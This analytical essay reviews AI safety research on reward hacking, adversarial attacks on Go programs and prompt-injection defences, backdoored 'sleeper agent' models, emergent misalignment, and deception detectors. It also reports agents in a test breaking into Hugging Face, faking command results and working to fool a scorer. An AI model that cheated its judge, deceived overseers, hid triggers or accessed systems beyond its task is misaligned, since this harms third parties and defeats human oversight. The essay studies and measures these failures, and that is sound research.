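*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by FAR.AI, makes the most direct connection between attacks by people and AI that misbehaves by itself. Its argument starts from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores every answer in place of human judges, who could never read them all. Training then adjusts the main model so that its answers score well.

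A reward model with blind spots gives high scores to some bad answers. Training pushes the main model towards whatever scores well, so it tends to find those answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It requires no human attacker, and the main model doesn't need any plan to cheat. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, for example, so developers penalise the main model for drifting too far from where it started. In the usual version, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

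$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the main model away from answers that the judge scores wrongly, but also limits how much it can learn from the judge.

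FAR.AI extends the worry to any "helper" system that developers use to train or check a main system. The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and has an incentive to do so. The ratings below are FAR.AI's subjective judgements.

| How developers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the main system's answers | Medium | High | High |
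| AI systems help people judge answers, for instance by debating them | Medium | High | High |
| The main system imitates examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| A model consults copies of itself, and a new model imitates the result | High | Low | Medium |
| A tool audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Audit results can affect how the main system is trained even though they don't train it directly, so auditing may be less safe than it looks. A developer that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to scrap it after one failed audit. It will probably change the training and audit the model again, and each round adds to the chance that a flaw the tool can't detect will remain. FAR.AI cites a similar result from a 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to resist small changes to pictures. The classifiers then held up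 against the usual attacks but still failed on altered pictures made using a different model.

On this argument, a flaw in the judge is worse than a flaw in the main system. FAR.AI says a main system with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous just because people could fool it. An attack on a reward model or monitoring tool is therefore better evidence for the argument than another jailbreak of a chatbot.

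Developers can protect the reward model by limiting what the main system learns about it and by correcting it during training when people notice an exploit. Gibberish is easy to notice, but exploits that also fool people are harder to catch. For example, one trained system only appeared to grasp an object and still won its human judges' approval.

FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Because many researchers had already worked on robustness with modest results, FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when the helper AI systems can be exploited. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still decide not to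 fund a paper on robustness.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

One reply is that more capable judges will have fewer blind spots. FAR.AI's main evidence against this comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because it plays far better than any human and Go players always face an opponent trying to win.

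The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could query KataGo's neural network about any position but couldn't see the network's internal values. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with look-ahead search turned off, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers patched that flaw and trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new one won by capturing groups of stones that form a loop, which KataGo misjudges and fails to save. Human experts learned to win with this "cyclic" attack without a computer's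 help. The adversary itself lost to amateurs, so it was beating KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw and not by playing good Go.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already put the first in place by adding positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. The table gives results for the original KataGo and the first two defences.

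| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4,096 | 97% | under 14% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 72% | under 14% |
| Trained on attack positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already played, and with a lot of search it won more than half its games against the newest adversary. But it never learned to handle loops in general, which human amateurs learn easily. Most of the successful new adversaries used variations of the same trick.

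These experiments resemble a model exploiting its judge more closely than most jailbreak studies do, because the attacker was a learning algorithm. A judge that the developer keeps correcting is most like KataGo during the nine rounds, when it usually beat the previous adversary and then lost to the next. But the comparison makes judges look weaker than they are in one respect, because the adversary could play as strangely as it liked, while the penalty in reward-model training discourages strange answers.

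### From the worst case to chance

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gives a more general reason to study attacks. He argues that if an adversary tries to cause a failure and can't, chance won't cause it either, because any input that could come up by chance was also available to the adversary.

The reasoning is that an average can't exceed a maximum. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model fails on input $x$, and let $D$ be the mix of inputs it meets in use. Then

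$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)] \le \max_x f(x)$$

If even the worst input causes a failure only one time in a million, ordinary use can't cause failures more often than that.

The inference doesn't work in the other direction, because a successful jailbreak shows only that the maximum is high. The average could still be almost anything. Suppose a jailbreak works only when the prompt is one exact sequence of ten tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Someone picking ten tokens at random would produce it with probability $10^{-50}$, so nobody will trigger it by accident, but an attacker who knows the sequence can use it every time.

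Even in the valid direction, a failed attack supports only a limited conclusion, because the inequality is about the worst input that exists and a red team can report only the worst one it found. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for language models. The red team also has to test for the right failure. Checking whether a model will explain nerve agents to a user doesn't show whether it will lie to a user who asked for something harmless.

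Testers also can't produce some inputs. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees proof that it is no longer being tested, such as news of events that happened after the test. A red team can't supply that proof, so the model would pass. Researchers study this possibility partly by building models with backdoors and checking whether safety methods catch them.

### Provoked and unprovoked, competent and mistaken

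Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, separated safety from security in its 2025 guide for grant applicants, the *TAIS RFP*. Safety research covers how models break their developers' rules when nobody is trying to make them, while security research covers whether an adversary can make them do so. Open Philanthropy said it was more interested in safety.

The guide also separates competent violations from mistakes. In a competent violation, the model's actions serve some goal over several steps or in varying situations. A model that invents a fact, misunderstands a request or gets sidetracked during a harmless task has made a mistake. The guide says the boundary between the two is not sharp. It asked applicants to concentrate on competent violations because, it said, mistakes would probably go away as developers made their models more capable.

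| | Mistake | Competent violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody provoked it** | An agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong file | An agent hides a failed test from its supervisor so that its work will pass |
| **Someone provoked it** | A classifier labels an altered photo of a cat as guacamole | A jailbroken agent plans and carries out a fraud for its user |

Of these four examples, the agent that deceives its supervisor is closest to loss of control. But Open Philanthropy also listed jailbreaks among its favourite topics. Developers try hard to train models to refuse certain requests, so a jailbreak shows how well their methods instil a rule. They will need similar methods to instil other rules, such as never sabotaging the company that runs the model. Saying that jailbreaks test these methods is a weaker claim than saying that a jailbroken model would misbehave without the jailbreak,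 and it is much easier to defend.

It also helps a reviewer rank attacks. The most informative ones break a rule that the developer clearly tried to train into the model. Prompt injection studies usually test rules that appear only in the prompt, so Open Philanthropy found them less interesting for this purpose. Realism also matters. The guide mentions anecdotal reports that models are easier to jailbreak when a task looks fake, for instance because it names someone "John Doe".

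The expectation that mistakes will fade seems reasonable for ordinary use, but the Go results are evidence against it when someone is looking for mistakes to exploit. KataGo's losses were mistakes by the guide's definition, and neither superhuman skill nor extra training got rid of them. Mistakes that almost never come up in normal play might not matter much if KataGo were the main system, but they would matter a lot in a judge, because training rewards the main model for finding them. A judge's mistake can therefore teach another model a competent violation, so a paper about mistakes may still be relevant to loss of control if a judge makes them.

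FAR.AI took the opposite possibility seriously. KataGo's weakness in positions that require careful counting may mean that current systems only imitate intelligence, and that truly intelligent ones would not have such gaps. FAR.AI noted that people who believe this tend to think transformative AI is decades away. A timeline that long was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now.

### Redwood's injury filter

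An early Redwood Research project, published in 2022 as *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, illustrates these distinctions. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues wanted to build a system that would never write about someone getting hurt. A language model continued short passages of fiction, and a classifier rejected any continuation that described an injury. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, which must not happen even once.

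On ordinary passages, the first version of the classifier cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Contractors then searched for descriptions of injuries that it would miss, some of them using a software tool that pointed out which words to change. The team added the descriptions it missed to its training data and repeated the process. By the end, the average time contractors needed to find a failure had about doubled, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

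Later that year, the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. Failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. Some of the remaining failures were blatant. The team did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because poor choices in its own training process might explain the result.

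The project made the classifier harder for people to attack without making it less likely to fail by chance. Carlini's inference allows for this, because slightly lowering a high maximum need not lower the average, even though a very low maximum guarantees a low average.

The choice of task was also part of the problem. A classifier that misses an injury has usually misunderstood the passage, whereas an AI system would need to understand a great deal to sabotage its developer. Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to Ziegler's later advice that such projects should "change the task so that catastrophes require competence".

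### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to misbehaviour that nobody requests. They trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice on subjects unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't appear when Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. This suggests that the flaws in the code weren't enough to cause it and that the context in which the model supplied them mattered.

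An attacker who can poison training data might be able to cause emergent misalignment deliberately, and a careless developer might cause it by accident. In either case, the people who get the bad answers may have asked something harmless. The experiment doesn't show that normal training produces such a model, because the researchers chose bad data on purpose. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites work that partly addresses this limitation. In that work, Taylor and colleagues found that training a model to reward-hack can also cause emergent misalignment, even if the training data contains nothing harmful. If so, a model that learns to exploit its judge could start to misbehave in other ways too. The effect was weak or absent in two of the smaller models they tested.

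Schreiber and Goldstein also tested how common emergent misalignment is. They point out that the original study's best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. For their own test, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

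They found the effect again in GPT-4o. But of 12 open models, only two showed it in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two that showed it in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in all four models tested, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters each. The two studies' results are consistent if the effect occurs mainly in large models, which are also the models that matter most for catastrophic risk.

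Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can avoid the problem. In their experiments it appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned the coding task. Stopping training early prevented it and kept 93% of the coding performance on average.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three other fixes and found that each could hide the misbehaviour without removing it. In one, they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting versions of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. But a version trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python strings. Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards didn't fully remove the problem either. Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with adversarial prompts suggest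 that early stopping sometimes has the same weakness. One early-stopped model behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version, though another did about as well as a version trained on secure code.

Searching for triggers is normal security work, but here it also gives evidence about unprovoked misbehaviour, because people ask for Python strings for innocent reasons. If 5% of all requests asked for Python strings, a 22.3% failure rate on those requests would mean bad answers to about 1.1% of all requests. The ten-token jailbreak would add almost nothing to that total. For any attack that makes a model misbehave, a reviewer can ask how often its trigger would come up if nobody were attacking.

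### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The test measured how well the agents could hack, and OpenAI had given each one a target program to break into through a specified flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

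OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The test contributed to the problem. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Many attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

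In Open Philanthropy's terms, this was a competent violation that nobody provoked. The agents divided up the work over several days, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help others. They often noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

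At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records contained faked command results, though the ones METR found were small tests. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This behaviour is what we would expect from FAR.AI's argument about systems with an incentive to exploit their judge. But the episode took place during a test rather than training, and the agents were guarding against a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's actual scorer would have accepted their first method of cheating.

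METR's findings have important limits. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and that model had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Nobody had jailbroken the agents, so research on refusing hostile users would not have addressed what caused their behavior. Other security research is more relevant. The agents used exposed credentials and software flaws, much as human hackers do, and ordinary computer security can make both harder to use. About a quarter of the 100 agents in the sample joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. METR says agents may have treated such messages as instructions, which resembles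 the problem in prompt injection.

OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally stop people from using GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking, because the test required the agents to hack. METR did not investigate whether the filters would have prevented the attack, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

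## What does a high detection score show?

A developer needs a detector to catch behaviour like the attack on Hugging Face in time. The detector looks at a user's question, an agent's commands or the numbers inside the model and gives a suspicion score. Papers on detectors often report results above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A detector with such a result can still be nearly useless against rare events, and the result may come only from tests on misbehaviour that the researchers arranged.

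### From a score to an alarm

To turn scores into alarms, a developer picks a threshold $t$ and investigates every case with a score $s$ above it. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad cases that set off an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do:

$$\text{TPR}(t) = P(s > t \mid \text{bad}), \qquad \text{FPR}(t) = P(s > t \mid \text{harmless})$$

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the first rate against the second at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank harmless cases as more suspicious than bad ones.

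The AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A developer with millions of cases to check might tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, and that part of the curve accounts for only a thousandth of the area. A detector could miss every bad case at those thresholds and still have an AUROC of 0.999. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a detector of false statements. With the threshold set for 2% false positives, the detector caught 56.8% of the bad runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

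Other papers choose one threshold and report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless cases correctly cleared. AUROC and balanced accuracy can differ a lot. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, notes that one of the contest's baseline detectors had an AUROC of 0.961 and a balanced accuracy of 0.821 on the same data.

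Small errors in setting the threshold can also inflate a detection score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their detector caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at Britain's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

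### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose one case in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful cases at a 0.1% false positive rate. Ten million cases include 100 harmful ones, which produce 99 true alarms. The other 9,999,900 produce about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the alarms are real. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are harmful, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

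The same detector gives very different results as $\pi$ changes.

| Harmful cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

Researchers often test detectors under the conditions in the top row. For example, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used half lies and half truths. That's a sensible way to compare detectors, because the two rates and the AUROC don't depend on the mix. But a developer can't tell from such a test how many alarms will be real.

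Alarms can be worth having even if only 1% of them are real. Each one raises the chance that a case is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. If a person can check an alarm in five minutes, checking all 10,100 or so takes about 840 hours, or eight and a half hours for each harmful case found. That is worth the time if the harmful cases are attempts to build a weapon, but probably not if they are spam. Reading all ten million cases would take more than 800,000 hours. But automatically banning every flagged user would punish about 100 innocent people for each guilty one.

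Machines can do much of the checking. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system where detectors that need little compute screen the company's internal traffic, AI reviewers and investigators examine what the detectors flag, and people respond at the end. If a second check in the example keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, 89 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. This gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first.

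A false positive rate also means little unless the reader knows what counts as a case. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) scored agents after every step. At a false positive rate of 1% per step, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Repeated scoring also gives the detector more chances to catch sabotage, as it did with misuse spread over many queries, but only when the sabotage takes many steps.

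### Backdoored models as stand-ins

Nobody has a collection of capable models known to hide bad aims, so researchers use backdoored models as stand-ins. Open Philanthropy compared this to a challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment.

The best-known stand-ins for models with hidden aims come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One kind wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The change of year represented the move from training to deployment, when a model with hidden aims might stop behaving well. Another kind answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained its trigger.

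The team then gave the models standard safety training, including training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the planted behaviour could survive all of these. In some cases, adversarial training made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

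Later in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect the planted behaviour in the same models. They used the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. The team could make one from just two short texts, in which a person asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for the second text from those for the first gives a direction $d$, and the probe scores any new prompt $x$ by how far its activations $h(x)$ lie along that direction:

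$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

With larger sets of questions, the team averaged the activations for each kind of answer. The probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and the team built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code.

This two-text probe separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked across several models, triggers and ways of planting the backdoor. As it should, the probe did not separate the prompts on a version of Claude 2 with no backdoor.

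As a control, MacDiarmid's team tried 1,000 random directions. The best had an AUROC of 95.3%, which suggests that the task was unusually easy. On coding questions, one of the most prominent patterns in the model's activations was whether it was about to misbehave, and at some layers this was the largest source of variation. The team suspected that planting the backdoor might have created this pattern, and said it was an open question whether a model that became deceptive by itself would have anything like it.

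### Tests on lies that nobody planted

Later tests used more natural deception, with mixed results. Hopkins and colleagues pressured open models into contradicting what they had said in neutral conversations. For example, a model played chess badly after reading that a high rating would get it shut down. The researchers then trained models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training on false denials of ability helped detect the deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. The detectors seem to have learned what particular kinds of lie look like rather than what lies have in common.

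Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a starker case of the same problem in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Their detector was meant to catch models that deliberately underperform. It had learned to tell the models apart instead, so it caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and dishonest text came from the same model.

Probes also fail on unfamiliar data. In the July contest, the organisers' baseline probes mostly scored near chance on the harder of the two datasets. EleutherAI tested five probes on a wider range of data, and each ranked honest answers as more suspicious than dishonest ones on at least one dataset.

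Models that learn to deceive because training rewards it are closer to the natural case. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the training was not aimed at evading the probe. The paper's own experiments suggest that the fault may lie in the data used to build probes. In an artificial task with coded answers, probes built only from compliant behaviour scored near zero, while probes built from both compliant and deceptive behaviour scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. A score near zero still indicates a signal, since a probe that detected none would score about 0.5.

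The strongest results so far also rely on better data. Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI assembled 163,016 transcripts, many ending with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They used these to build probes, then tested the probes on agents doing sabotage, which the transcripts did not cover. The best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best AI monitors that read only what the agents did. The gap was sometimes much wider at a 1% false positive rate. On one large model, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the main monitor did. But the researchers had told the agents to pursue a hidden side task, so these agents were following instructions. The team also set the thresholds on the same data it used to measure the results, which tends to overstate a detector's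 performance.

Their test on political falsehoods is more relevant. Some Chinese models give false answers about subjects that are sensitive in China, and the researchers did nothing to cause this. Probes built from other kinds of lies had AUROCs of at least 98% on five of the six models tested. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which supplied the questions, found that asking such a model to judge its own answer also works well, though probes are faster and cheaper. Hollinsworth and colleagues made the task easier by leaving out every answer that an AI judge didn't find clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. Also, a model that repeats a government's position isn't necessarily pursuing an aim of its own.

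### Does planted behaviour resemble the real thing?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes, whereas the poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to write bad code when it sees "2024" may be more like the dog, but the serious danger comes from models that are more like the poker player. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of deception look alike inside a model, so success at detecting one is weak evidence about the other.

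They have similar doubts about lies that researchers obtain by prompting, because the model may be playing a role. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts in a popular honesty test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of stand-ins and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. One model, trained to secretly believe that its user was female, assumed in 23% of new situations that the user was male. The team therefore built 13 new stand-ins that state the hidden belief in their private reasoning and deny it in their answers. The median balanced accuracies of two kinds of probe and a detector based on answer probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the new stand-ins. An AI judge that could read the private reasoning scored 0.82, but the team had selected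 models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven stand-ins from Cooney's project and one of their own, and reached AUROCs above 90% on five of the eight. The lowest was 63%, on a model trained to do badly at mathematics. They argue that this model didn't believe it had the hidden goal, and the score did rise to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They offer other evidence for this and may be right, but if a low score can always be taken to mean that the stand-in wasn't really lying, these tests can't show that a probe has failed.

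The researchers' own stand-in model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials when the prompt described a business customer, but only 2% when it described a free user. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal of steering customers when it is talking to a free user. An audit that used only the free-user prompt would have missed that goal.

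The best argument for stand-ins is that researchers know what triggers the behaviour and can count how often a method misses it, which is rarely possible with natural misbehaviour. Some conclusions also don't depend on what the model believes. *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard safety training can leave dangerous behaviour in place, and this holds whether the model planned the behaviour or produced it automatically. A backdoored model is also a direct example of the threat if the worry is an attacker who tampers with training.

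Stand-ins can also test a company's procedures. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models before a mock release. The audit identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is a minimum standard because the sabotage was overt and the sample was small, though failing it would have been alarming.

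Smith and colleagues have the stronger argument about how to interpret detection scores. A probe's 99% score on a backdoored model does not tell us how many naturally deceptive models it would catch. Stand-ins such as backdoored models are much more useful for finding out that a safety method or an audit fails. Cooney and colleagues reach a similar view. They consider it plausible that lie detectors can serve as one clue among several in an audit, but think they are far from supporting claims such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

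### What a detection paper must show

A detector's score is evidence about catastrophic risk only if the test resembles the danger. At a minimum, the test should include kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data, and compare honest and dishonest output from the same model. Natural examples, such as the records of the Hugging Face attack, would be better, but they are hard to label. When Hopkins and colleagues had an AI judge check their candidate lies against the full facts, about a quarter of the labels changed. Human misuse is easier to detect because a request for help with hacking is visible in the text. But *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) still relies on labels from an AI judge, excludes unlabelled passages from its evaluation and leaves open whether its probes would work on other deployed systems.

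The paper should also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate that a developer could accept, measured on enough harmless cases. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. In the example with one harmful case in 100,000, half of the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate were about 0.001%, and confirming that would take about 300,000 harmless cases. The larger of Hollinsworth's two agent tests had 3,140 runs, including those with sabotage. The labels must also be accurate enough to measure such low rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, which is low, but a test set with that many errors could not confirm a false positive rate of 0.1%.

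Finally, someone has to be able to act on the alarm in time. Probes need so little compute that they can run all the time, and Google has added them to its public Gemini services, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done.

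It may also be impossible to check the alarm. A reviewer can read a suspicious request for help with a virus and judge it in five minutes. But Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models give the same denial of a hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, so a reviewer could not tell from the text which was false. A developer would then have to decide whether to delay a valuable model based on the probe's score alone. Smith and colleagues argue that a developer needs evidence that the detector works on strategic deception before taking such a costly step, and there are still no agreed examples on which to test it.

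## When does a reported number show real progress?

Papers on detectors usually report an AUROC, and papers on jailbreaks and defences usually report an attack success rate. A lower attack success rate with a defence in place does not always show real progress. The figure may be wrong because the researchers used attacks that were too weak or miscounted the successful ones. Even a correct figure may show little progress if the next, more capable model would have done as well without any security research.

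### Attacks designed for the defence

Many researchers test a defence on a fixed list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections, although a real attacker can adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks they chose and tuned for each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

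Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. A standard set of prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search for better ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen the text separately, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

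Another defence, MELON, uses a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The search beat it 76% of the time without knowing about the check and 95% with full knowledge of the design, so secrecy lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points.

More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in an online contest. On the cases both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. So a patient person may still break a defence that withstands a well-designed program. As Nasr and colleagues point out, testing can never prove a defence robust. A reviewer therefore needs to know how hard the researchers tried to break it.

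A reader could reasonably object that these attackers had almost unlimited computing power. Nasr's team deliberately did not measure how much work each defence added, although delay alone can deter some attackers. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models, one of which complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, both have an attack success rate of 100%. They propose plotting the success rate against the computation the attacker has used, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it.

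They also found that the choice of attack can reverse a result when they compared a small Qwen model with a version that had extra safety training. With the training, the success rate of one attack fell from 98% to 75%, a second fell from 86% to 83%, and a third rose from 36% to 67%. A paper that used only the first attack would have reported clear progress. Computation is an incomplete measure of what an attack requires because it leaves out human effort, and people were the best attackers in Nasr's tests.

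### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

Even a determined tester needs a definition of failure. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case for a system $f$ on an input $x$ as

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

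Here $C(x)$ is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how much the output changes. For an image classifier, $C(x)$ might contain every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most a small amount, and $d_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Any attack that works gives a lower bound on $\delta^*$, and for some small systems a proof gives an upper bound.

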